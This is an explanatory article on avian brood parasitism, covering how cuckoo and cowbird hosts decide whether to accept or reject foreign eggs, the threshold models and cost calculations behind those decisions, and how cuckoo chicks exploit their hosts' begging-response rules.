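# How brood parasites exploit their hosts' decision rules, and whether exploiters force coherent behaviour

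## Brood parasites and the hosts that accept them

A brood parasite lays its eggs in another animal's nest and leaves the nest's owner, called the host, to raise the young. Brood parasitism occurs in insects and fishes as well as birds. Some birds do it only occasionally, or only to their own species. According to Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, about 1% of bird species breed only by laying in other species' nests, and this way of breeding evolved separately seven times among cuckoos, cowbirds, finches, honeyguides and ducks.

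Hosts lose some or all of their own young when they raise a parasite's. Yet many keep a foreign egg that a person can spot at a glance. The common cuckoo of Europe and Asia and the brown-headed cowbird of North America are two of the most closely studied parasites, and their chicks have very different effects on the host's brood.

### The common cuckoo

Cuckoos have laid in the nests of at least 125 European species of passerine, the order that includes the songbirds. Stokke, Ratikainen and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics determining host suitability for a generalist parasite*, found that cuckoos favour middle-sized species that breed in grassland or scrub and feed their nestlings on insects, and that they avoid species that nest in cavities. But each female lays mostly in the nests of one or a few host species, and her eggs match the host's eggs to a varying degree.

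According to Nicholas Davies's review *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (1999), a female cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season. She comes to the nest in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying, removes one host egg, lays her own in its place and leaves in under ten seconds. In *Why cuckoos remove host eggs* (2023), Wang, Zhao and colleagues filmed cuckoos laying in the nests of Oriental reed warblers in China. Laying took 5.1 seconds on average in nests that held eggs and 8.1 seconds in empty ones. The cuckoos bit an egg as they laid, and laying was just as fast when the researchers replaced the eggs with a soft blue stick, which suggests that having something to grip speeds up laying. Cuckoos usually carry off one or two host eggs afterwards. Speed is useful because hosts attack laying cuckoos and occasionally kill them, and because reed warblers that have seen a cuckoo at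 the nest reject more eggs.

The cuckoo's egg needs about a day less incubation than the host's eggs, so it hatches first. The hatchling, still naked and blind, then pushes the host's eggs and any chicks over the rim of the nest. Davies says this happens a few hours after hatching, but *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* (Anderson, Moskát and colleagues, 2009) reports that it begins after two days on average in the deep nests of great reed warblers. A species whose chick evicts the host's eggs and chicks is called an evicting parasite.

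A cuckoo mother could remove the whole host clutch herself, but she leaves eviction to her newly hatched chick. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this is because hosts typically abandon a nest containing only a single foreign egg, so a cuckoo that emptied the nest would lose her own egg too. A chick that left its nestmates in place would have to compete with them for food, and would grow poorly or die, so eviction has to happen soon after hatching. The researchers measured how eviction affects the chick's growth by leaving the host's eggs in 21 Hungarian nests and removing them from 17 others. Chicks that had to evict were 2.4 g lighter on days three to five and 4.8 g lighter on days six to eight, but the difference had gone by the time they left the nest, at about 85 g. The study did not cover effects later in life.

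Hosts feed the cuckoo chick for about 20 days in the nest and for two more weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their own weight. A reed warbler, a small marsh bird that lays four eggs on average, loses all its potential young, along with five weeks, part of which it could have spent on a second nest.

### The brown-headed cowbird

Cowbird chicks do not evict the host's eggs or chicks, so the parents feed a mixed brood, sometimes with more than one cowbird in it. In *Declining Brown-Headed Cowbird (Molothrus ater) Populations Are Associated with Landscape-Specific Reductions*, Cox, Thompson and colleagues (2012) used 20 years of nest records from Missouri and found an average of 1.43 cowbird eggs in each parasitised nest of the indigo bunting, a small songbird, and 1.09 in each parasitised nest of the Acadian flycatcher.

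Cowbird chicks harm the host's young mainly by taking their food. A cowbird chick is larger than the chicks of a small host and takes most of what the parents bring, so the smaller chicks often starve. Yellow warblers in Manitoba seldom raise more than one chick of their own to leave a parasitised nest able to fly, compared with three or four from an unparasitised nest, according to *Evolutionary significance of antiparasite, antipredator and learning phenotypes of avian nest defence*. Larger hosts lose fewer chicks. Predators add to the damage. In Missouri, parasitised nests survived at lower rates than others, and one likely reason is that the loud begging of cowbird chicks attracts predators.

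Lorenzana and Sealy (1999), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Parasitism by the Brown-Headed Cowbird*, defined the cost of parasitism as how many fewer young fledge from parasitised nests than from unparasitised ones, as did 95% of the studies they pooled. This measure leaves out later losses, such as the parents' chance of another brood, but it allows a rough comparison between hosts. A reed warbler with a cuckoo chick loses everything in the nest. A yellow warbler with a cowbird chick loses two or three young out of three or four, and a large host may lose few.

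The difference affects what a host can gain by deserting a parasitised nest. A pair that will raise none of its own young has good reason to desert and start again, while a pair that can still raise one or two has some reason to stay. Feeney and colleagues link this to how adult parasites behave. Species whose chicks destroy the host's brood rely on concealment and speed when laying, because a host that discovers them may abandon the nest. Cowbirds can be much more open. When shiny cowbirds, a South American relative of the brown-headed species, came to lay in mockingbird nests, the owners attacked them fiercely in about 80% of cases, but the cowbirds stayed until they had laid.

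### Acceptors and rejecters

A host that keeps a foreign egg or chick is an acceptor, and one that removes or abandons it is a rejecter. Biologists also classify whole species this way, by placing a foreign egg, often a painted model, in a number of nests and checking later how the owners responded. In the long-running experiments on reed warblers at Wicken Fen, in eastern England, an egg counts as accepted if the birds are still incubating it six days after completing the clutch, and as rejected if it has disappeared or the birds have deserted the nest.

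Davies gathered the results of such tests for eggs that looked unlike the host's own. He classed a species as an acceptor if fewer than 25% of its nests rejected the egg, a rejecter if more than 75% did, and intermediate otherwise. Of 51 species that cowbirds use as hosts in North and South America, 27 (53%) were acceptors, 5 were intermediate and 19 were rejecters. Of 58 species that cuckoos use in Europe and Africa, 15 (26%) were acceptors, 17 were intermediate and 26 were rejecters. Cowbird hosts thus tended more towards the extremes than cuckoo hosts did.

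These counts are rough. Experimenters used different model eggs, with no common measure of how unlike the host's own they were, and rejection varies between populations of the same species and over time. Thorogood and Davies (2013) report in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* that reed warblers at Wicken Fen rejected 31 of 42 model eggs unlike their own in 1985–86 but 11 of 59 in 2012, after cuckoos had become scarce there. By Davies's cut-offs, that change would move the population from the top of the intermediate class into the acceptors. There are still real differences between species. Researchers tested sixteen cuckoo hosts in both Britain and Norway, and the species ranked in much the same order in the two countries. Differences in method also seem unlikely to account for 42 of 109 species being acceptors.

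The best-known acceptor is the dunnock, a small songbird and one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain. Its own eggs are plain turquoise blue, but it does not reject the cuckoo's pale brown, densely spotted egg. Lack of exposure cannot explain this, because cuckoos lay in dunnock nests about as often as in those of hosts that have evolved rejection. In southern Africa, bulbuls also appear to tolerate the plain white eggs that Jacobin cuckoos lay among their spotted ones.

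Other hosts draw fine distinctions. The reed warblers that rejected nearly three-quarters of the odd-looking eggs in 1985–86 rejected only one of 25 model eggs painted to resemble their own. Fork-tailed drongos, which are hosts of the African cuckoo, make even finer distinctions. As a group, the cuckoo's eggs match drongo eggs almost perfectly, but eggs vary from one drongo to another, so any one cuckoo egg is unlikely to match those in the nest where it is laid. The model in *When perfection isn't enough* predicts that drongos reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs. A host described as a "rejecter" may also reject only particular kinds of egg. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, found that grey bushchats in China rejected 93.3% of white eggs from a finch, the white-rumped munia, but only 5.56% of blue model eggs.

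Each of these birds follows a decision rule, a fixed or learned way of turning what it perceives into an action. The reed warbler's rule is roughly to reject eggs that differ enough from those it has learned as its own. The dunnock behaves as if its rule were to keep any egg in the nest. No host of the common cuckoo in Davies's review rejects the cuckoo's chick, so even hosts that reject odd eggs follow a rule like the dunnock's once the eggs have hatched. Keeping whatever is in the nest never fails when no parasite has visited, since everything there belongs to the owner.

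### How often hosts meet a parasite

Whether such a rule serves a host well depends partly on the parasitism rate, the share of the host population's nests that contain a parasite's egg. The rate for reed warblers at Wicken Fen was 24% in 1985 and 1% in 2012. Across Britain it was about 6% in the 1980s. *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports common cuckoo eggs in 0.87% of the nests of one bunting species and 0.45% of those of another over five breeding seasons in China.

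Cowbirds tend to parasitise their hosts more heavily, but most nests usually escape them too. In Missouri, Cox and colleagues counted cowbird eggs or chicks in 28% of 1,524 indigo bunting nests, 22% of 367 cardinal nests and 7% of 1,021 Acadian flycatcher nests. The predicted rate fell from 33% where forest covered about a quarter of the land to 3% where it covered nearly all of it. Rates can also vary widely from year to year within one population. In *Impact of Brood Parasitism by Brown-Headed Cowbirds on Red-Winged Blackbird Reproductive Success*, Clotfelter and Yasukawa (1999) followed red-winged blackbirds for 14 years and found annual rates from 2% to 32%.

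There are exceptions. Cuckoos parasitise 41% to 68% of great reed warbler nests a year at Anderson and colleagues' Hungarian sites, and 34% to 66% of Oriental reed warbler nests at one of the Chinese sites. In Pennsylvania, Mumme and Lignac found cowbird eggs in nearly half of the nests that hooded warblers began early in the season. Researchers describe the Hungarian figures as unusual, and *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* gives a range of 10% to 35% for several cuckoo hosts at other sites.

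Parasitism can be rarer for an individual bird than these percentages suggest. Between 33% and 52% of adult reed warblers survive from one year to the next, according to *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, so an adult breeds for an average of about two seasons at most. If it nests once a season at the British parasitism rate of 6%, it has roughly a nine in ten chance of never having a cuckoo's egg in its nest. The remaining one in ten loses a whole brood, which may be half the young it would have raised. Throwing out strange eggs can protect against that loss, but a host that does so sometimes throws out its own.

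Biologists have two main explanations for why some hosts accept brood parasites. The first, evolutionary lag, is that these hosts would do better to reject, but rejection has not yet arisen or spread among them. The second, evolutionary equilibrium, is that acceptance persists because it does at least as well as rejection once the drawbacks of rejecting are counted.

The choice between the lag and equilibrium explanations bears on whether an exploiter that benefits from an agent's errors forces the agent to stop making them. Cuckoos benefit whenever a dunnock keeps a spotted brown egg among its blue ones, yet dunnocks still accept such eggs. This is an error that selection has yet to remove if the lag explanation is right, but it may not be an error at all if the equilibrium explanation is right.

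## How hosts decide which eggs to reject

How often a rejecter throws out its own eggs by mistake depends on how it tells them from foreign eggs. The results of most experiments on rejecters fit a simple rule. The bird learns what its own eggs look like, forming what biologists call a template. It rejects any egg in the nest that differs from the template by more than a certain amount, called the acceptance threshold.

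A bird with a strict threshold removes more parasite eggs than one with a lax threshold. But because eggs vary even within one clutch, it also throws out more of its own, a mistake biologists call a recognition error.

### How hosts learn their own eggs

Stephen Rothstein's experiments in the 1970s on North American hosts of the cowbird gave early evidence that some hosts learn what their own eggs look like during their first breeding attempt, by a process like the imprinting that leads a gosling to follow its mother. These birds may need to see only the first egg of the clutch, so even a yearling can reject a cowbird's egg.

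If hosts learn, inexperienced birds should accept more foreign eggs than older ones. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, tested this on great reed warblers in central Japan. They followed 65 nests that held a real cuckoo egg, 51 of them parasitised by cuckoos and 14 by the researchers. They also caught many of the females and checked their tails for worn juvenile feathers, which yearlings often keep. Of the 19 females with juvenile feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo egg, compared with 9 of the 30 without them.

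Laying dates gave similar evidence, since yearlings tend to start later than older birds. Females that laid early in the season rejected 87% of cuckoo eggs, and those that laid in the middle rejected 30%. All eight of the last females to lay rejected the egg, and most of these were probably on their second nest. If some birds were born acceptors and others born rejecters, it is hard to see why the acceptors would mostly lay in the middle of the season.

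In *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* (1995), the same researchers, Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, controlled which eggs female great reed warblers saw. They painted great reed warbler eggs dark brown. In some nests they swapped a single host egg for a brown one at the end of laying, and nearly every female rejected it. In other nests they replaced each egg with a brown one soon after the female laid it, so she had very little time to see her own. Early breeders still rejected the brown eggs in 18 of 19 nests, but mid-season breeders, who were younger on average, did so in only 10 of 17.

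Some females in the second group began incubating a full clutch of brown eggs. After three days the researchers returned one of her own eggs to each of them. Three of the four early breeders threw out all the brown eggs within 36 hours, but only one of the eight mid-season breeders did so, and she took more than three days. Lotem and colleagues suggest that the older females recognised the returned egg because they remembered their own eggs from the year before.

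Younger females also got better with practice. When the researchers put a light brown egg in their first nest of the season, 22 of 32 rejected it. Another group first incubated a normal clutch, which the researchers then removed, and 20 of 22 rejected the light brown egg in their second nest. Early breeders did not improve. The younger birds could have matured between the two nests, but that would not explain the brown-clutch experiment, in which females at the same stage responded differently.

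No young female that had seen only brown eggs rejected her own egg when it was returned, although the simplest account of learning predicts that she would take the brown eggs for her own. She may have learned each of her eggs by seeing it briefly before the swap, or birds may be born with a preference for eggs like those of their species. Other experiments did produce the expected mistake. According to Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, Strausberger and Rothstein replaced the first clutches of inexperienced hosts with model eggs, and the birds came to reject their own. Xu and colleagues also cite a study of bluethroats that found no role for learning, so hosts may differ in how much they depend on it.

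### Template or odd egg out

A host could in principle reject eggs without a template by removing whichever egg differs most from the others in the clutch, a rule biologists call discordancy. This would work as long as the host's own eggs were in the majority.

The early breeders in Japan, by contrast, rejected brown eggs even when every egg in the nest was brown and none stood out. In 26 of 28 cases, females of either age group that rejected a brown clutch threw the eggs out one at a time, and deserted only when the nest was empty or held a single egg of their own. Deserting at once would have saved time, but cuckoos never replace a whole clutch, so great reed warblers have had no occasion to evolve a better response, and these females applied their usual rule to each egg in turn.

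Yan, Wang and Liang (2025), in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, put a single egg into nests that were finished but still empty. The warblers rejected all 12 plain budgerigar eggs and 10 of 12 budgerigar eggs painted with black spots, although they had no eggs of their own in the nest to compare them with. They accepted all 10 eggs from other Oriental reed warblers.

The accepted eggs also show that the birds do not remove everything that appears before they start laying. Reed warblers in England do seem to follow such a rule, since Davies reports that they reject even well-matched model eggs that appear before their own first egg. For the Oriental reed warbler, a template is the more likely explanation, but Yan and colleagues could not tell whether it was learned or inborn because they did not know which birds had bred before. The birds may instead have kept the eggs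 of their own species because they were unsure about them.

Discordancy seems to play some part in certain species. *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* describes an experiment in which great reed warblers with mostly poorly matched eggs in their clutch rejected even a single well-matched egg, because it was in the minority. Ye and Yang (2026) report in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit* that ashy-throated parrotbills also combine a template with comparison inside the clutch. Most evidence still favours a template as the main method, with comparison inside the clutch as an addition.

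### Where to set the threshold

The template does not always let a host identify a foreign egg, because the egg can look like one of the host's own. In one population of reed warblers and great reed warblers, researchers added to nests either an egg of the host's own species from another nest or such an egg painted plain brown or blue. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports that reed warblers rejected 61.8% of the painted eggs but only 3.6% of the unpainted ones. Great reed warblers rejected 92.9% of the painted eggs and 13.6% of the unpainted ones.

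Great reed warblers in Japan also gave graded responses. They rejected 61.5% of real cuckoo eggs, which matched their own fairly well, and 94% of dark brown eggs, which matched very poorly. They took 3.7 days on average to reject the cuckoo eggs and 1.5 days to reject the dark brown ones. Lotem and colleagues take this to mean that nearly every bird can reject eggs but that individuals differ in how poor a match they tolerate, so more of them keep a well-matched egg.

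The standard engineering approach to problems like this is signal detection theory, which was developed for deciding whether a faint or noisy signal is real when acting on a false signal and missing a true one are both harmful. In 1989, H. K. Reeve worked out how animals should set acceptance thresholds when they have to tell one class of individuals from another. Ten years later, Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem applied signal detection theory to cuckoo eggs.

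The basic result takes only a few steps. Suppose a host examines the oddest-looking egg in its nest, and that if a parasite has laid there, this egg is the parasite's. Let x be the difference between the egg and the template. Four other quantities matter:

- p is the parasitism rate, so 1 − p is the share of nests without a parasite's egg.
- f_own(x) is how often the oddest egg in an unparasitised nest differs from the template by x, and f_foreign(x) is how often a parasite's egg does.
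- B is what the host gains by removing a parasite's egg.
- C is what it loses by removing one of its own.

Rejecting gives an average gain of p × f_foreign(x) × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × f_own(x) × C. The host does better to reject when the gain is larger, which is when

f_foreign(x) / f_own(x) > (1 − p)C / pB

The left side is how many times more common an egg this odd is among parasite eggs than among the host's own. It normally rises with x, so the best threshold is the single value of x beyond which rejecting an egg does more good than harm. The right side grows as parasitism becomes rarer or mistaken rejections become more harmful, and the host should then tolerate odder eggs.

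Suppose that removing a cuckoo's egg saves three host eggs and that removing a host egg by mistake loses one. At a parasitism rate of 24%, the rate at Wicken Fen in 1985, a host should reject an egg if its appearance is more than about 1.06 times as likely for a cuckoo's egg as for one of the host's own. At the British average of 6%, the ratio has to be above 5.2. A host should therefore reject some eggs in one population that it should keep in another.

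This reasoning explains the acceptance of well-matched eggs far better than it explains the dunnock's acceptance of poorly matched ones. A brown spotted egg is almost never a dunnock's own, so the ratio on the left is enormous, and dunnocks should benefit from rejecting such an egg even where cuckoos are very rare. If dunnocks are right to accept it, rejection must have some disadvantage other than the risk of confusing the two kinds of egg.

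### When rejecting pays for a reed warbler

In 1996, Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik used measured error rates to calculate these losses for reed warblers, and Davies gives the figures in his review. The calculation is for cuckoo eggs that match the host's well, and it counts the host's own eggs that survive in the nest.

A reed warbler that always accepts keeps all four of its eggs if no cuckoo comes and none if one does.

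A warbler that rejects does better in a parasitised nest than one that accepts, but it makes mistakes. In 30% of rejections it removes its own eggs and leaves the cuckoo's, so it still loses everything. In the other 70% it removes the cuckoo's egg, but the cuckoo has already taken one of the warbler's eggs, and the warbler cracks an average of half an egg during the ejection, so 2.5 remain. On average, a rejecter is left with 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.75 eggs.

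The researchers assumed that a rejecter also makes mistakes in 30% of unparasitised nests. In those nests it loses 1.2 eggs on average and keeps 2.8, so its average across all unparasitised nests is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8, or about 3.6 eggs.

A rejecter therefore ends up with 1.75 more eggs than an acceptor in a parasitised nest and 0.4 fewer in an unparasitised one. If p is the parasitism rate, an acceptor averages 4(1 − p) eggs and a rejecter 3.6(1 − p) + 1.75p. The two are equal when 0.4(1 − p) = 1.75p, which gives p = 0.4 / 2.15, or about 19%. Above this critical parasitism rate, rejecting leaves the host with more young than accepting.

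| | Eggs left if the host accepts | Eggs left if the host rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Unparasitised nest | 4 | 3.6 |
| Parasitised nest | 0 | 1.75 |
| Average at 6% parasitism | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| Average at 19% parasitism | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| Average at 24% parasitism | 3.04 | 3.16 |

At the average British parasitism rate of 6%, accepting is better than rejecting by about a quarter of an egg per nest. Cuckoos benefit from this rule, but a host that followed the alternative would do worse on average, so the parasite's benefit doesn't show that the host could gain by changing its behaviour.

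The birds' behaviour roughly agrees with this. Reed warblers that had not seen a cuckoo at the nest accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. Parasitism at the English study sites was 22% in 1985, just above the critical rate, but fell to 9% the next year, and birds are unlikely to track each year's rate exactly.

The figure of 19% depends slightly on rounding and much more on the assumed error rate in unparasitised nests. Using the unrounded average of 3.64 for those nests lowers the critical rate to 17%. If rejecters made mistakes in 10% of unparasitised nests, they would lose only 0.12 eggs there, and the critical rate would fall to about 6%, the British average. A bird that has seen nothing suspicious may well make fewer mistakes than one with a cuckoo's egg in its nest.

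Lotem and colleagues built a similar model for great reed warblers and turned the question round, asking how frequent errors must be before accepting pays. In their model a host that rejects correctly keeps all but one of its X eggs, and a mistake in an unparasitised nest costs one egg. Accepting and rejecting are equally good when the error rate e satisfies (1 − p)e = p(1 − e)(X − 1), which gives

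e = p(X − 1) / (1 + p(X − 2))

At a parasitism rate of 20%, a great reed warbler with a clutch of four would do better to accept a foreign egg only if it made mistakes more than 43% of the time. At a parasitism rate of 5%, that threshold falls to 14%. If great reed warblers made mistakes 30% of the time, as reed warblers do, accepting would be better when the parasitism rate was below 12.5%. The corresponding rate for reed warblers is higher, at 19%, mainly because great reed warblers seldom break their own eggs.

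Errors by great reed warblers were hard to find. In one parasitised nest a host egg disappeared instead of the foreign one, and in one unparasitised nest the female buried an egg that was slightly darker than the rest. From the numbers of vanished eggs and deserted nests, Lotem estimated that unparasitised birds mistakenly eject an egg in fewer than 14% of nests and mistakenly desert fewer than 5%. These are upper limits, since eggs vanish for other reasons too. But most of the birds that reject eggs are older females, so young females may make mistakes at a different rate if they try to reject.

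### Broken eggs, small bills and wrong lessons

Hosts can damage their own eggs when they remove a foreign one. Great reed warblers peck a hole in the cuckoo's egg, drink some of the contents and carry the egg off by the edge of the hole. Eggs broke in 12% of their attempts to eject cuckoo eggs, and the females then deserted the nest. When the ejection succeeded, a host egg went missing with the cuckoo's in only 2 of 57 cases, a much lower rate than the reed warbler's average loss of half an egg per ejection.

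Cowbird eggs have thick shells, and hosts with small bills are less able to eject them. Such a host has to either accept the egg or abandon the nest. Great reed warblers lose fairly little by deserting. At least 80% of those that lost a nest built another, and about half of the new nests produced young, about the same proportion as for undisturbed nests. Successful second nests fledged an average of 3.2 young, compared with 3.9 in undisturbed nests. A second nest is worth less to a bird that has few nest sites to choose from or whose food runs short later in the season. If that bird can also raise some of its own chicks beside a cowbird, staying may be the better choice.

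A young host that learns what its eggs look like from its first clutch may mistake a parasite's egg for one of its own, an error called misimprinting, and accept similar eggs for the rest of its life. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which birds that saw a parasite-like egg at the start of their clutch later accepted more foreign eggs. The risk is smaller if the host revises its template with each new clutch, as some species appear to do. Learning to recognise chicks in this way would be far more harmful for hosts of an evicting parasite, which may be one reason they accept its chicks.

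A host can reduce the risk of misimprinting by learning quickly, for instance from its first egg alone, but it may then reject its own later eggs if they look slightly different. Lotem and colleagues argue that this is why young great reed warblers take longer to learn and accept more foreign eggs in the meantime. Young females' clutches do vary more in shade. On a five-point scale of this variation, 10 of 24 clutches from females with juvenile feathers scored above 3, compared with 7 of 40 from other females.

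To test whether such variation could mislead a bird, the researchers photographed three clutches in which the female had rejected a light brown egg and five natural clutches that varied strongly. Eight people ranked the photographs and found the clutches with the rejected egg no more variable than the natural ones. Some birds therefore reject eggs for differences that occur naturally in other females' clutches. A young bird that set its threshold that strictly before it had seen its whole clutch would probably throw out its own eggs.

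Whether slow learning is best depends on the parasitism rate. When parasites are common, a young bird that tolerates odd eggs is likely to learn to accept a parasite's egg as its own, so quick learning is safer. When parasites are rare, most odd eggs are the bird's own, so slow learning is better. Lotem and colleagues suggest that cowbird hosts can learn from a single egg because they face high parasitism and because cowbird eggs usually look very different from the hosts' eggs.

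The test of this argument in Japan is incomplete. Parasitism at the study site was 20%, 21% and 8% in three successive years, and at 20% young birds would have to make mistakes 43% to 50% of the time, depending on clutch size, for accepting eggs to be the better strategy. The researchers think the regional rate is closer to 1% to 6%, which would require far fewer mistakes, and they argue that this rate is the one that has shaped the birds' behaviour. They could not measure how often young females would make mistakes, so they could not show that the long learning period is the best available. Cuckoos were also absent from the site 30 years earlier, so the birds may not have adjusted to them yet.

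### Changing the threshold

If the best threshold depends on the risk of parasitism, a host that can judge the risk should change its behaviour as the risk changes. Biologists use the term plasticity for such changes in an individual's behaviour, which involve no genetic change.

Seeing a cuckoo can make a host more likely to reject an egg. When Davies and Brooke placed a stuffed cuckoo on reed warbler nests, the birds rejected 56% of well-matched model eggs, compared with 3% otherwise. Cuckoos sometimes visit nests only to inspect them, so a sighting makes a cuckoo egg more likely but not certain. If it were certain, every bird should have rejected. It is still unclear why 44% of the birds kept the egg. They may have needed stronger evidence than the others to reject an egg, or given less weight to seeing the cuckoo.

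Hosts' responses also depend on when an egg appears and, in some species, on whether they are nearby. Reed warblers were more likely to reject a well-matched egg added at dawn, when they lay their own eggs, than one added in the afternoon, when they are more often away. Hanley, Samaš and colleagues (2015), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, found that female blackbirds ejected a foreign egg more often and sooner if experimenters flushed them from the nest before adding it. These females stayed close by and could probably see what was happening. Song thrushes flew farther away, and flushing made no difference to their response.

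Behaviour can also change over years. At Wicken Fen, rejection began to fall well before 2012. Davies reports that by 1995–97 parasitism there had already dropped to between 2% and 6%, and the share of reed warblers that rejected poorly matched model eggs had dropped from 75% to 25%. Calculations suggest that this was too fast for genetic change, so the birds were probably adjusting their behaviour as cuckoos became scarce. Rejection also falls during each season as parasitism does, and populations that cuckoos do not use reject fewer model eggs than parasitised populations nearby. This plasticity complicates comparisons between species, because a population that accepts foreign eggs may contain many birds that would reject them if cuckoos returned.

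#### Experience of a foreign egg

A foreign egg in the nest is evidence of parasitism, so Xu and colleagues tested whether finding one makes American robins more likely to reject another. Robins reject cowbird eggs, but they reject a deep blue model egg only about half the time, so that rate had room to rise. The researchers first added either a spotted cowbird-like egg or a blue egg like the robin's own, removed it after a day if the robin had not, and then added a deep blue egg. Robins rejected the deep blue egg in 18 of 23 nests that had first received the cowbird-like egg, compared with 9 of 20 that had received the robin-like egg.

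Li and colleagues found a larger effect in grey bushchats, which otherwise kept nearly every blue model egg. Six of the 11 bushchats that had first rejected a white munia egg went on to reject a blue one. Great reed warblers changed in the same direction in an earlier experiment by Hauber, Moskát and Bán. However, the 11 bushchats were further into incubation than those given only a blue egg, and had had longer to look at their own eggs. Too few bushchats kept the munia egg to serve as a comparison, so Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of the first egg from the effect of time.

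Xu and colleagues also built a model of how learning from a rejected egg would affect evolution. Each host in the model lays two clutches. It compares the largest egg in the nest with the second largest, and size here stands for any feature of appearance. If the difference equals the host's threshold b, the host discards the largest egg half the time, and it does so more often as the difference grows. After discarding an egg, whether its own or the cowbird's, the host uses a stricter threshold in its second clutch:

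new threshold = b − ε × (difference between the two eggs)

Here ε is the strength of learning. The starting threshold b passes to the next generation but the learned change does not.

In the model, hosts evolved a stricter starting threshold as ε rose from very low values, even though a bird that can learn to be strict has less need to be born strict. Cowbird eggs also became more like host eggs, as long as parasitism was not too high. In the run where the match improved, cowbirds laid in a fifth of the nests. With very strong learning, the cowbird's egg evolved to be smaller than the host's, hosts threw out more of their own eggs, and the starting threshold began to loosen again.

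This last result depends on hosts always discarding the largest egg, and Xu and colleagues expect that real hosts would evolve to reject unusually small eggs as well. The model's hosts also use a form of odd-egg-out rule, while most evidence from nests favours a template. The robin experiment shows that experience changes a robin's next decision. The model assumes that this change lasts until the next clutch, which the experiment could not show because it covered two days in one nest.

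#### Nesting stage and the decision to eject

Red-whiskered bulbuls reject more foreign eggs during laying than during incubation, as one might expect, since cuckoos mostly lay while the host is laying. But in *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that Oriental reed warblers could still recognise foreign eggs well after their own had hatched.

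Green-backed tits tend to accept foreign eggs during laying and reject them during incubation, the reverse of what the risk of parasitism would suggest. Ye and Yang put a white munia egg into 16 nests during laying, and every female kept it until her clutch was complete. Once incubation began, 15 of the 16 rejected it. When they added the egg at the start of incubation instead, 12 of 13 females rejected it. The tits cover their eggs with moss while they are laying, probably to hide them from predators, and uncover them to incubate. Ye and Yang think the females cannot see the foreign egg until then, though they did not test this by uncovering the eggs early. If they are right, a defence against predators leaves the nest open to parasites for a few days. Cuckoos are not known to parasitize green-backed tits, so the delay may not harm the tits at present.

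A host that recognises a foreign egg may still keep it. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, filmed Daurian redstarts in China before and after adding a model cuckoo egg to 96 nests. They counted a female as recognising the egg if she pecked at it, since redstarts never pecked at their own. Females looked at the clutch about 9 times an hour beforehand and 15 times afterwards. Those that looked more often were more likely to peck the foreign egg, but no more likely to eject it. Some females pecked the egg and kept it, and most of these laid blue eggs, which the cuckoo's pale blue egg resembles.

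In earlier work on the same species, all the redstarts that recognised a foreign egg ejected it when the risk of parasitism was high, but half kept it when there was no risk. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, likewise argue that a host may keep an egg it has recognised if parasitism is unlikely or if ejecting the egg could damage the clutch. An accepted egg is therefore weak evidence that the host was fooled. Experimenters who record only whether the egg is still there after six days cannot tell whether the bird failed to recognise it or recognised it and kept it.

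## How parasitic chicks get themselves fed

Once a young cuckoo has emptied the nest, its hosts keep it, but it still has to get enough food from them. It grows about as fast as a whole brood of four reed warblers and needs about as much food, but reed warblers bring less food to one chick than to four.

### How parents decide how much to bring

Nestlings beg by stretching up, opening their brightly coloured mouths, or gapes, and calling. Parents cannot observe hunger directly, so they adjust their feeding to this display. The display is a fairly reliable guide to hunger because exaggerated begging has drawbacks for the chick. Begging may use energy, the noise can attract predators, and extra food for one chick can leave less for siblings that share its genes. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) point out that a parasitic chick is unrelated to the adults that feed it and usually to its nestmates,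 so it may have less reason to hold back.

*Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) showed that reed warbler parents respond to both the total area of open mouths and the rate of calling. Together, the two signals indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. Mouth area depends on how many chicks are begging and how big they are, while begging also becomes more intense as chicks get hungrier.

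The simplest rule of this kind is a sum:

feeding rate = a + b × (mouth area) + c × (call rate)

Here a, b and c are constants for the host species, and b and c are positive. The real rule may not be a simple sum, but any rule in which more of one signal makes up for less of the other can be exploited in the same way. A chick that shows less mouth area than a brood can still get a brood's ration if it calls fast enough. The extra calls it needs equal b/c times the shortfall in mouth area.

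To find out whether parents bring exactly as much food as the chicks demand, Kilner and her co-authors estimated one equation linking the chicks' need to their begging and another linking begging to the parents' feeding. Kilner explained in an interview with Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that the two equations use different units, so nobody can combine them to check this.

### The cuckoo's calls

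Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, first tested whether a cuckoo chick's size alone was enough to explain how much its hosts feed it. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same mass as a cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks less than a cuckoo, and about as much as a single chick of their own.

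A cuckoo chick calls much faster than the other chicks. It makes about 5.6 calls a second, while one reed warbler chick makes about 0.3 and a whole reed warbler brood can reach about 3.6. Blackbird and song thrush chicks make about one.

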